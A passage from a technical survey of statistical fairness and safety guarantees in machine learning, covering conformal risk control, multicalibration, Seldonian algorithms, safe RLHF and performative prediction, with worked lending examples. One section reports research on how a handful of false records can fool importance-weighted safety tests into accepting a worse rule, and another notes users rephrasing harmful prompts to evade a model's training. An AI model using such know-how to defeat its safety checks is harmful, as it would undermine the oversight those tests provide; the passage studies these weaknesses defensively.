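One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one. The new loss falls steadily, so the theorem applies, but a single bad region among the strict settings then counts against all the less strict ones. Aldirawi and colleagues instead lower α by a margin of

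√(ln(2m) / (2n)) + 1 / (2√(2n · ln(2m)))

For 100 settings, the margin is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 points with 10,000. A lender with 1,000 cases and a tolerance of 5% couldn't use this correction, because the margin is larger than the tolerance. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the uncorrected rule can overshoot the tolerance by an amount that scales as √(ln(m)/n), so a better analysis of the same rule couldn't remove the margin for every loss.

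In February 2026, Angelopoulos proposed a correction that depends on how the particular loss behaves. It uses *algorithmic stability*, which measures how much the result changes when one case is missing. One procedure chooses a setting from all n + 1 cases. A second leaves out each case in turn, chooses a setting from the remaining n, and computes the loss on the omitted case. The number β is an upper limit on how much higher, in expectation, the average loss is in the second procedure than in the first. If the first procedure has an expected loss of at most α − β, then a setting chosen from n cases has an expected loss of at most α on a new case. For losses that fall steadily, the usual conformal rule has β = 0, which recovers the original theorem.

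The lender has to estimate β. Angelopoulos draws repeated samples from the calibration data, with replacement, and averages the leave-one-out difference over them. There is no proof yet that this estimate is reliable, so in practice the corrected method's guarantee is only approximate. In a test on 1,000 photographs, the classifier could decline to answer and had to be right on 90% of its answers. The estimated β was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test answered less often, as expected of a method with a high-probability guarantee. In a test on outlining polyps, with 500 images, the estimated β was only 0.007 points.

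### Correcting recidivism predictions for overlapping groups

Angelopoulos also applied stability to COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The data covered 6,787 people in Florida and five overlapping groups: black, white, Hispanic, male and female. He divided each score, which runs from 1 to 10, by ten and treated the result as a predicted probability. He then fitted a correction for each group by least squares on 1,000 of the records, and added the corrections for a person's race and sex to that person's prediction.

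Least squares makes the average error in each group zero on the calibration records. If the fit is stable, the average error for new people in each group is also close to zero. The estimated β was 0.0018, so a more cautious version of the method needed almost no extra adjustment. Over 100 resamplings, the corrected predictions were close to unbiased in all five groups.

One of the theorem's conditions, that no group indicator can be worked out from the others, appears to fail here. Everyone in this dataset has one of the three races and one of the two sexes, so anyone who isn't male, for example, is female. Leaving out one indicator would fix this without changing what the corrections can do.

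The guarantee covers black defendants and women, but not black women specifically. It also concerns average predictions, so it doesn't ensure equal false positive rates, which were the subject of the dispute over COMPAS.

### Separate guarantees for separate groups

A system can meet its tolerance for average loss overall but far exceed it in one group. In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) simulated three equally common groups with losses from 0 to 4 and a tolerance of 0.5. A single threshold gave an average loss of 0.497 overall but 1.091 in the hardest group. When they calibrated a separate threshold for each group, the average loss was close to 0.5 in all three.

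For groups that don't overlap, this is the conformal rule applied to each group separately. It gives each group an expectation guarantee, provided the group has enough data. With losses between 0 and 1, a group needs at least 1/α − 1 cases before the rule can choose anything other than the strictest setting. At a tolerance (α) of 5%, that is 19 cases, compared with the 59 clean cases that a high-probability guarantee requires.

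Aldirawi and Guo prove that this minimum applies not only to the conformal rule but to any rule that uses no randomness and only the group's own cases. Suppose such a rule relaxes its setting when a group has 18 calibration cases, all with zero loss. Take 19 cases in random order, of which exactly one has a loss of 1 at the relaxed setting, and use the first 18 for calibration. The unseen case is the one with the loss with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. When that happens, the 18 calibration cases all have zero loss and the rule relaxes, so its expected loss exceeds 5%. Borrowing data from other groups could help, but needs further assumptions.

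Splitting overlapping groups into every possible combination makes the shortage worse. Aldirawi and Guo study two alternatives that keep the expectation guarantee for each original group. The first calibrates a threshold for each group on all its members and gives a person in several groups the strictest of those groups' thresholds. For models that return sets of answers, this means combining the groups' sets. The second measures the loss of the complete set that the system will return, then uses one threshold for everyone that is strict enough for every group.

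Neither method is always better. In a simulation with three possible answers, 6,400 cases and a tolerance of 0.10, combining the groups' sets gave 2.87 answers on average, with a worst-group loss of 0.055. Calibrating the complete set gave 2.74 answers on average, with a worst-group loss of 0.088, which is closer to the tolerance.

The result was the opposite for 2,428 eye images that a model graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy. The loss was the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the predicted set, and the tolerance was 0.1. An ordinary single threshold gave a loss of 0.208 for severe cases. Combining the groups' sets brought every group's loss below 0.06 with 2.32 grades per set. Calibrating the complete set required 2.52 grades per set, because the severe cases forced a strict cutoff on all cases. Calibrating each grade separately failed for grade 3, which had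 about 24 calibration cases but needed at least 39 at this loss scale. Aldirawi and Guo couldn't verify how the grading model's training data had been separated from these images, so they treat the comparison as descriptive.

### Falling back on broader groups

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges groups in a tree, from all questions at the top to narrow categories at the bottom. A language model answers a question if the model's uncertainty is below the threshold for the narrowest certified group. Otherwise, the method tries the next broader group, and the model declines to answer if no threshold allows it. The method calibrates the broader groups only on the questions that the narrower ones leave unanswered, because those are the ones they will handle. The thresholds come from exact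 binomial bounds, rather than the conformal risk control named in the title, with δ divided by the number of groups.

Salem and colleagues tested three models on 1,172 school science questions, grouped by difficulty, with α = 10% and δ = 5%. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 500 times.

| Model | Questions answered, one threshold | Questions answered, tree | Trials above 10% errors, one threshold | Trials above 10% errors, tree |
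|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The single threshold exceeded the tolerance about twice as often as δ allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample, but an exact binomial bound is valid for any sample size. A more likely cause is that they chose the threshold from 100 candidates without a correction. Learn then Test was designed for this situation, in which the error rate among answered questions can rise or fall as the threshold tightens. Some of the excess may also come from how the data were split, because a calibration half that happens to be easy leaves a harder half for testing.

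The tree has the same weakness, because its correction covers the number of groups but not the 100 thresholds tried within each one. The zeros in the table may be due more to how conservative the system became than to a valid proof. For Qwen, the error rate among answered questions was 1.8%, far below the tolerance. The tested version also uses the same data to choose the thresholds and to decide which questions reach the broader groups. A version with separate data for each level avoids this reuse, but the share of questions it answered was 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points lower.

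Group thresholds were most useful when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half the test questions hard. Qwen exceeded the tolerance in 47% of trials with a single threshold, but in none with a separate threshold for each difficulty level. Because they had defined difficulty by Qwen's uncertainty, which could exaggerate the effect, they repeated the test using another model's uncertainty. Qwen then exceeded the tolerance in 31% of trials with a single threshold and 2% with separate ones. On a harder test with questions from many subjects, the models answered almost no questions at the same tolerance.

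### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* corrects a model's outputs until they are accurate on average in many overlapping groups at once. Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024), in *Fair Risk Control*, extend it to outputs with many parts, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to every word. Let s measure how far an output is from its target, and let w be a function that picks out a group, equal to 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The requirement is

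E[s · w] ≤ α for every w on the list

Including −w as well as w limits errors in both directions. The algorithm repeatedly searches for a w that breaks the limit and shifts the outputs for that group slightly in the opposite direction.

Correcting one group can make another miss its limit, but the process still ends if s is the slope of an overall penalty, such as squared error. Each step then lowers the penalty by at least a fixed amount, and the penalty can't fall below a certain level. The number of steps grows as 1/α². The version for finite samples uses new calibration data at every step and meets all the limits with probability at least 1 − δ. The total data it needs grows roughly as 1/α⁴, so halving the tolerance α takes about 16 times as many cases.

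The formula also gives small groups a weaker guarantee. Since w is zero for everyone outside the group, the average error within the group can be as large as α divided by the group's share of the population. With α = 0.5 percentage points, a group that makes up 10% of the population could have an average error of 5 points.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- **Word prediction:** They adjusted the language model BERT so that words such as stereotyped job titles were about equally likely in sentences about men and about women. The weighted disparities for the types of words they measured fell below the tolerance of 0.002. The model's general prediction error hardly changed, going from 9.9291 to 9.9285.
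- **Document classification:** They used 46,985 scientific abstracts and allowed the model to name a broad field when it was unsure of the exact topic. For each answer the model could give, they wanted it to be correct 92.5% to 97.5% of the time. Their method achieved this for every answer, while standard conformal calibration failed for computer science and medicine.
- **Face segmentation:** They aimed for a model that outlines faces to miss 7.5% of the relevant pixels, within half a point, across gender and racial groups. Their method met this target, but it classified 86% of pixels correctly, compared with 92% for standard conformal calibration.

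The face dataset contained only 118 images, far fewer than the 40,000 given by the 1/α² term alone at a tolerance α of half a percentage point. The face result is therefore encouraging, but it does not guarantee that the bound holds.

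## How can training itself refuse to return an unfair or unsafe model?

Training can search a vast number of possible models for a fairer or safer one, whereas calibration after training can only choose among behaviours a model already has. But such a large search will also turn up models that look acceptable only by luck, and most training methods return a model however weak the evidence that it is fair or safe. Designers often add a penalty for unfairness to the error that training minimises, but then someone has to choose its size. If the penalty is too small, the model stays unfair, and if it is too large, the model loses more accuracy than necessary.

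*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presented a family of training algorithms that enforce constraint functions, called Seldonian after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. When the data can't support the required guarantee, a Seldonian algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

### The steps of a Seldonian algorithm

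Let D be the data and a(D) whatever algorithm a returns after training on D. The algorithm must satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

By convention, g is zero for "No Solution Found", so returning no model never counts as a violation. The condition applies to the algorithm as a whole, not to any one model. An algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy it, so designers also try to make the algorithm return accurate models as often as possible.

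The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data into a selection set and a safety set. For predicting grades, Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the data in the selection set and 80% in the safety set.
2. Use the selection set to find the most accurate model that seems likely to pass the safety test. This model is the candidate.
3. Use the safety set to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g.
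4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The second step includes a prediction because the most accurate model of all may have little chance of passing. In the version based on Student's t-test, a standard method for bounding an average, the prediction is

predicted bound = m + 2 × t × s/√n

Here m and s are the average and standard deviation of the candidate's results on the selection set, n is the number of cases in the safety set, and t is about 1.65 when samples are large and δ = 0.05. The safety test uses the same formula without the 2, and takes m and s from the safety set. The formula above includes the 2 as a precaution, because the algorithm picked the candidate partly for its good results on the selection set, and it will probably do worse on new cases.

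Suppose the lender has 1,000 reviewed files, 200 for selection and 800 for safety, and wants at most α = 5% wrongful refusals. A model with 8 wrongful refusals among the 200 has a predicted bound of 6.3%, so the algorithm passes over it, however accurate it is. A model with 6 has a predicted bound just under 5% and can become the candidate. If it then makes 24 wrongful refusals in the safety set, the bound is 4.0% and the algorithm returns it. If it makes 36, the bound is 5.7% and the algorithm returns no model.

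The guarantee follows from the validity of the upper bound. The algorithm violates the requirement only if it returns a candidate whose true g is above zero. It returns a candidate only when the upper bound on g is zero or less, so a violation requires the bound to be below the true value. With a valid bound, this happens with probability at most δ. This holds for any candidate, so a poor choice in the second step leads to more "No Solution Found" messages but not to more violations.

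The proof requires that the safety set play no part in choosing the candidate, just as calibration data must stay out of training. Otherwise, a model could memorise 1,000 safety cases and make no wrongful refusals on them. The exact binomial bound would then be 0.3%, however often the model wrongly refused new applicants. A milder form of the problem arises when an owner sees "No Solution Found", adjusts the training and tests again on the same safety set.

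Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if its bound relies on an approximation, as the t-test does when it treats the sample average as normally distributed. The approximation is usually good for large samples, but it can fail badly when violations are rare. Suppose α is 0.5%, the candidate's true violation rate is 1%, and the safety set has 100 cases. There is a 37% chance that the set contains no violations. In that case the sample standard deviation is zero, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero and the candidate passes. The failure probability is therefore at least 37%, although the owner asked for at most 5%. The exact binomial bound for the same clean sample is 3%, which is above α, so the candidate correctly fails.

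### Predicting grades without favouring men

In the grade-prediction experiment, Thomas and colleagues used nine entrance exam scores to predict the average grades of 43,303 university students in Brazil over their first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. They allowed a gap of up to 0.05 grade points between men's and women's average errors, with δ = 0.05. The quasi-Seldonian versions used a t-test, and two of them also included a penalty for unfairness.

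| Method | Gap between men's and women's average errors |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Linear regression, small penalty | 0.26 |
| Linear regression, larger penalty | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian, no penalty | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian, small penalty | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian, larger penalty | 0.01 |

The three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The larger penalty nearly solved the problem without a safety test, but its results varied enough that Thomas and colleagues put its chance of exceeding the limit above 5%. An owner also couldn't have known in advance that this penalty would be large enough. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm met the limit even with the small penalty, which by itself had almost no effect. Its predictions had a slightly higher mean squared error than those of the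 standard methods.

Thomas and colleagues got these figures by training each method on all the students but one, predicting the grade of the student left out, and repeating this for every student. Because the training sets were almost identical, the experiment can't show how often the algorithm would fail on a new sample.

In a second experiment, classifiers predicted whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness and with 250 random training samples of each size. The Seldonian classifiers broke their fairness limits in fewer than 5% of trials under every definition. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two established methods for training fair classifiers, each broke at least one limit. Neither was designed for all five definitions, so some of these comparisons were unfair to them, but both often failed on the definitions they were designed for when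 data was scarce.

With small samples, the Seldonian classifiers were sometimes less accurate and often returned no model, but with enough data they were about as accurate as the best alternatives. The fairness limits were fairly loose, however, at 15 percentage points for demographic parity and 35 for equalised odds, and tighter ones would have required more data.

### Learning from decisions already made

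A student gets a grade whatever the model predicted, but a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. In a problem like the lender's, called a *contextual bandit*, the system sees a case, chooses one action and observes only that action's result. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presented RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm that learns a new decision rule from the records of an old one.

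Seldonian algorithms for such problems commonly use *importance weighting*, which multiplies each recorded result by

(chance that the new rule takes the recorded action) / (chance that the old rule took it)

If the old rule approved a type of applicant 20% of the time and the new rule would approve them 80% of the time, each recorded approval of that type counts four times. The weighted results then match, on average, what the new rule would produce. The method can't evaluate actions that the old rule never took, and actions that it rarely took get large weights, which widen the bounds.

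RobinHood accepts several fairness definitions at once, including ones that users write, and returns an unfair rule with probability at most δ. Metevier and colleagues tested it on lending and recidivism data and on a tutoring system, for which they ran a user study. According to *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), RobinHood's trial-and-error search makes it hard to apply to large datasets with many variables, and its results may be overly conservative. ELF, a later Seldonian algorithm, constrains the delayed effects of decisions on people.

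The insulin experiment by Thomas and colleagues also used importance weighting. The patient was a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes, and a formula with two personal settings converted blood sugar and meal size into a dose. Under the existing treatment, the settings varied from day to day within ranges chosen by a physician. The algorithm could replace these ranges with any of 27 narrower ones. With so few options, it could test each one on all the records, dividing δ among the tests, and didn't need to split the data.

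The constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the existing treatment. For comparison, a standard algorithm chose the treatment with the best predicted score for overall blood sugar control. Although that score penalised low blood sugar more heavily than high, the algorithm often chose treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials.

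The safety requirement caused little delay. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes changed the treatment after a month of data, began doing so frequently at around 75 days, and always did so after about five months. Around 75 days is also when the standard algorithm's choices became safe 95% of the time.

The new treatments slightly increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint didn't cover. When Thomas and colleagues constrained time with high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned nothing in any of 32 trials. This was correct, because each of the 27 options either increased that time or lowered the overall score.

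### Language models trained on human preferences

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. With a single score, greater helpfulness can make up for greater harm. Safe RLHF separates the two by training a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on judgments of harm. It then maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below a threshold.

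Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian safety test. During training, their method replaces the limit on average cost with a stricter one:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ threshold

K grows as δ shrinks, and it is larger when the safety set is small. The trained model then answers prompts from the safety set, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is too high, the method returns nothing. (The published pseudocode compares the bound with zero instead of the threshold. For thresholds below zero, the proof works only if one first subtracts the threshold from each cost.)

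Chittepu and colleagues used three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. To measure the failure rate, they trained the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with δ = 0.1 and a threshold of zero. Every run returned a model, and none of the models was unsafe. Even if the runs were independent, 30 successes would give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure probability, just below the 10% that δ allows. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment is evidence that the stricter training works, but not that the test can stop a bad model.

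A separate experiment on Llama3.2-3B compared the new method with Safe RLHF, which the previous experiment didn't include. Each method had one run at each of five thresholds. Safe RLHF produced an unsafe model at each of the two strictest thresholds, and the new method produced none. Single runs can't establish how often either method fails. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It judged the new method's answers less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, and more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

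The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, which may differ from real harm. It also limits only the average score. If 95% of answers score −4 and 5% score +20, the average is −2.8, and the trained model can pass despite giving a very harmful answer to one prompt in twenty.

The threshold is also partly arbitrary. The cost model is trained only to predict which of two answers is more harmful, so adding 5 to every score would not change how well it fits the training data but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. A limit on the share of answers that human reviewers label harmful would be easier to interpret, but the reviewers would have to label new answers for every candidate model.

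### When the algorithm returns nothing

A Seldonian algorithm can need a lot of data before it returns a model. In a simulation with job applicants, Thomas and colleagues allowed the average errors for two groups to differ by at most 0.1, on a scale from −3 to 3. The version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time. The t-test version needed about 10,000, and its failure rate stayed below 5%. Bounds that adapt to the variance could bring the requirement below 300,000 without relying on the t-test's approximation.

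Thomas and colleagues reply that scarce data is no reason to use a method without a guarantee, and that an owner can often keep the existing system. Keeping it works well for insulin, because the constraint compares the new treatment with the existing one, so the existing one can't violate it. With a fixed tolerance, the existing system may be unacceptable too. If the lender's current model wrongly refuses 8% of qualified applicants, "No Solution Found" leaves that model in place, even though the result is safe under the theorem's definition.

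The same problem affects language models. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer who gets no solution might go back to a base model. But GPT-4 judged their trained Llama model less harmful than the version from before preference training on 85 of 100 prompts and more harmful on only 7, so going back could mean deploying a more harmful model. The guarantee protects users only if the fallback is known to be safe, and for some systems the only such fallback may be to switch them off.

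"No Solution Found" also doesn't show whether the algorithm lacked data or the requirements were impossible to meet together. If the candidate's estimated g is well below zero and only the upper bound is above zero, more data will probably help. If even the best candidates have estimates above zero on a large sample, the constraints may conflict, as they did in the high blood sugar experiment, and someone will have to relax one of them.

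### Corrupted safety data

The guarantee assumes that the safety data is genuine. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) asked how many false records would make a safety test accept a decision rule worse than the existing one. They studied two tests that use importance weighting, on a simple navigation task and an insulin simulation, each with 1,500 genuine records. One test accepted the worse rule after a single false record, while the other took 49, or about 3% of the enlarged dataset. Ozisik and Thomas point out that even without an attacker, a wrongly configured insulin pump could produce that many bad records in a morning.

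Importance weighting is largely responsible, because it can give a single record an enormous weight. A plain count is much harder to distort. If the lender's sample has 60 wrongful refusals in 1,000 cases, someone would have to add about 480 fake cases with no wrongful refusal to bring the exact binomial bound down to 5%.

Ozisik and Thomas's algorithm, Panacea, caps the weight of every record. In the insulin simulation, a strict cap raised the number of false records needed to defeat the more fragile test from 1 to 65, while a loose cap gave no protection. The user has to supply an upper limit on how many records might be corrupt, and the guarantee can fail if the true number is higher. Capping also lowers the new rule's estimated performance, so the algorithm keeps the old rule more often.

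### When the population changes

The safety test also assumes that future cases will resemble the safety set. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, relaxed this assumption for changes in the proportions of demographic groups. Their method, Shifty, needs no data from the new population. If the user knows what the new proportions will be, and the requirement covers all applicants, Shifty multiplies each result by

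(group's share after deployment) / (group's share in the training data)

and computes the upper bound from the weighted results. If the user knows only a range for each share, Shifty searches for the mix within those ranges that gives the highest bound, and returns the model only if that bound is acceptable.

Suppose the lender's safety set has 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, with 16 wrongful refusals in each group. The violation rates are then 2% for A and 8% for B. With α = 5%, δ = 0.05 and a t-test, the result depends on how large B's share might become.

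| Highest possible share of B | Estimated violation rate at that share | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 3.2% | 4.1% | Model returned |
| 30% | 3.8% | 4.9% | Model returned |
| 40% | 4.4% | 5.8% | No Solution Found |

The bound rises faster than the estimate because the larger weights on B's 200 cases add uncertainty. A wider range protects against more possible futures but makes the algorithm more likely to return no model.

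Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census data and the Brazilian student records, creating the demographic changes by resampling. Models from earlier methods, including ordinary Seldonian algorithms, sometimes became unfair after the change, but Shifty's did not. Shifty rarely failed to return a model, and with enough training data its models were as accurate as those from methods without a fairness guarantee. The tested version relies on a t-test and a numerical search for the worst demographic mix, so its guarantee is approximate.

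Shifty requires that nothing changes within each group. If the lender opens a branch in a new region, its group B applicants may have different jobs and payslips from those in the safety set, and reweighting the old files cannot correct for that. The user also has to know in advance which characteristic will change and by how much.

If the limit is on average risk, the lender could instead certify each group separately. When every group's risk is at most α, the risk of any mix of the groups is also at most α, so the lender doesn't have to forecast the mix. But this method needs enough cases from each group, and the example model would fail because its violation rate in B is 8%.

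Language models are harder to protect in this way. Chittepu and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts stays the same after deployment, but acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. A developer can't easily sort such prompts into groups with known ranges, because many are written only when someone tries to get around the model's training.

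## Why can a guarantee fail after deployment?

A certificate can be invalidated by changes that the deployed model causes or by changes that would have happened anyway. People write prompts to get around a language model's training only because the model is in use, whereas interest rates would rise with or without an automated lender. After an outside change, the lender can collect new data and certify again. If the lender's own model caused the change, a replacement model will change the population again, and the lender will see the new population only after deploying the replacement. The two kinds of change can look alike in the incoming data, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats detecting changes caused by the model as a problem in its own right.

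### The population a model creates

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects them to default. The higher payments then make default more likely.

Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the population of applicants and outcomes that results from deploying the model, and R(θ, D) the model's risk on a population D. A certificate based on old files bounds R(θ, D_old), where D_old is the population those files came from, but the lender needs a bound on R(θ, D(θ)), which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk.

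The usual response to a changed population is to retrain. A model is at a *stable point* if retraining on the population it creates produces the same model. The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk, and it can differ from a model at a stable point.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows why. Half of the applicants have strong credit records and half have weak ones. The model predicts that they will repay with probability 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ. A better prediction brings better loan terms, so the true probabilities are

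0.5 ± (0.2 + 0.2θ)

Without feedback, the best θ is 0.2. Once the lender deploys that model, the true figure for strong records rises from 70% to 74%, so repeated retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually 0.25. At 0.25, the model correctly predicts 75% and 25%.

The performative optimum is θ = 0.33. That model predicts repayment rates of 83% and 17%, while the true rates are 77% and 23%. Despite these errors, its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point, because it pushes people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. As a result, applicants with weak records repay less often, so "optimal" refers to the lender's loss, not the applicants' welfare.

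Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the population doesn't react too sharply to small changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Stable points lie close to optima under similar conditions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that without them a stable point can be far from optimal. Stability is easier to check than optimality. A lender can test for stability using one model and the data that model produces, but to confirm an optimum it must compare every possible model on the population that model would create (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

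At a stable point, the data stop changing in response to the model, so a certificate calculated there stays valid as long as the lender keeps that model and nothing outside changes. But retraining minimises average loss, and even the minimum may be above the limit α. Performative risk control, a more recent approach, is designed to keep the loss within α while the population responds to the model.

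### A fair lending rule that lowers credit scores

A certificate can also remain true while the people it was supposed to protect become worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending in which a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. For a borrower with a given score, the expected change is

(gain × chance of repaying) − (penalty × chance of default)

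A group's average change is the sum of this quantity over everyone in the group who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group. People the lender refuses count as zero.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 100. A loan then raises the expected score of anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. The lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it expects to profit only when that chance is above 80%. Of 100 applicants in group B, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, and 60 have a 40% chance. The lender approves applicants in order of their chance of repaying, starting with the highest.

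| Share of B approved | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | +7 points |
| 40% (best for B) | +8 points |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | −4 points |

If the most profitable approval rate for group A is 70%, and B is a small part of the market, demographic parity pushes B's approval rate close to 70% and B's scores fall. Equal opportunity can lower B's scores even more. For example, if 70% of A have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance, the lender approves 84% of the people in A who would repay. To match that in B, it has to approve 78% of the group, and B's average score drops by 7 points.

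Liu and colleagues prove that either fairness criterion can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that neither is always better. Maximising profit never lowers the average in their model, but only because they assume that any loan the lender expects to profit from is also expected to raise the borrower's score. Fairness criteria are more likely to help if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. Experiments with credit scores from 2003 were consistent with the theory.

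In the example, enforcing demographic parity would also mean that equal approval rates require even riskier loans in the next round. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the approval rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on lost profit. Choosing that rate requires a reliable model of how loans affect scores.

### Badly served users who leave

Average risk can fall because the people a system serves badly have left. In the earlier example, the violation rate was 2% in group A and 8% in group B. If B's share of applicants fell from 20% to 5%, the overall rate would drop from 3.2% to 2.3%, even though the rate within each group had not changed.

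Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when the owner also retrains on the users who remain. In their model, each group changes by the rule

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

where the share who stay falls as the group's risk rises. They simulated two groups of 1,000 users each, with 1,000 new users per group in every round. The first model was about equally accurate for both. Random fluctuations then left slightly fewer users in one group, retraining favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the first group had almost disappeared from the data.

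Equal treatment can therefore be unstable. In another of their examples, one group needs the answer 1, the other needs −1, and the loss is the squared error. When the groups are equal in size, the best single answer is 0, and both have a loss of 1. If the share of each group's users who stay is e^(−loss), a group that reaches 51% of users will have 51.1% in the next round, and the imbalance at first grows by about 10% a round. The model eventually gives one group its exact answer, while the other has a loss of 4.

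*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a model's predictions affect who keeps using it, retraining can settle at a stable point where a group of users has disappeared. In its example, 70% of users need the answer 1 and 30% need 0, so the best single answer is initially 0.7. The smaller group has the higher loss and shrinks until it is gone, which leaves an average loss of zero.

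Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is *distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains on the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. If that distance is at least (1/p − 1)², where p is the smallest group's share of the data, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on every group's loss. The owner needs a lower limit on p but not the group each person belongs to. In a text-autocomplete task, the method increased minority users' satisfaction.

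### Outcomes the lender never sees

A lender has no repayment data on the applicants it refused, which researchers call the problem of *selective labels*. Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay. Anywhere from none to all of the 400 refused applicants might have repaid. Equal opportunity depends on the share of applicants who would repay that the lender approves, and here that share could be anywhere from 59% (570 of 970) to 100%. Collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

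The records are also of little use for predicting the default rate of a model that approves more applicants. If a new version approves 100 of the people the old one refused, the default rate among all 700 borrowers could be anywhere from 4.3% to 18.6%. Retraining also can't correct a mistaken belief that some type of applicant is risky if the lender never lends to that type. The rule against wrongful refusals doesn't have this problem because a reviewer can check it from the file alone.

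*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) adds that a group the lender keeps refusing may stop applying, which leaves the lender with no data about that group. The lender could approve some applicants at random to learn what happens, but that costs money, and random decisions are hard to defend in other settings. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) mentions the example of deciding bail by coin flip.

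### Retraining on the system's own outputs

A guarantee can fail when the system influences the labels used to check it. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 8% of applicants, and reviewers who can see its recommendation agree with it in three-quarters of those cases. The recorded violation rate is then 2%, so the lender can certify that the model meets a tolerance of 5% when it doesn't. If the lender also retrains the model on the reviewers' decisions, most of the errors are treated as correct in the training data. Liu and colleagues point to a similar loop in policing, where sending more officers to neighbourhoods with high recorded crime leads to more recorded crime there.

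Systems that generate text can lose rare answers when each new model learns from the previous one's outputs. Suppose an answer should appear 0.5% of the time, and each new model reproduces the frequencies in 500 outputs from the previous one. The chance that the answer is missing from the first 500 is 0.995^500, or about 8%, and once it is missing it can't return. After ten rounds, the chance that it has been lost is about 65%. Calibration data drawn from the same outputs would not reveal the loss. Adding genuine data in every round makes it possible for the answer to return.

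### Fair in training and unfair in use

A fairness measure can change even if the same people keep applying. In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) consider a model that predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners. In the training data, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income applicants, regardless of sex. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners, and a loan multiplies their odds by ten. A model that uses only income is equally reliable for both sexes, and its predictions that someone won't become a homeowner are right 55% of the time.

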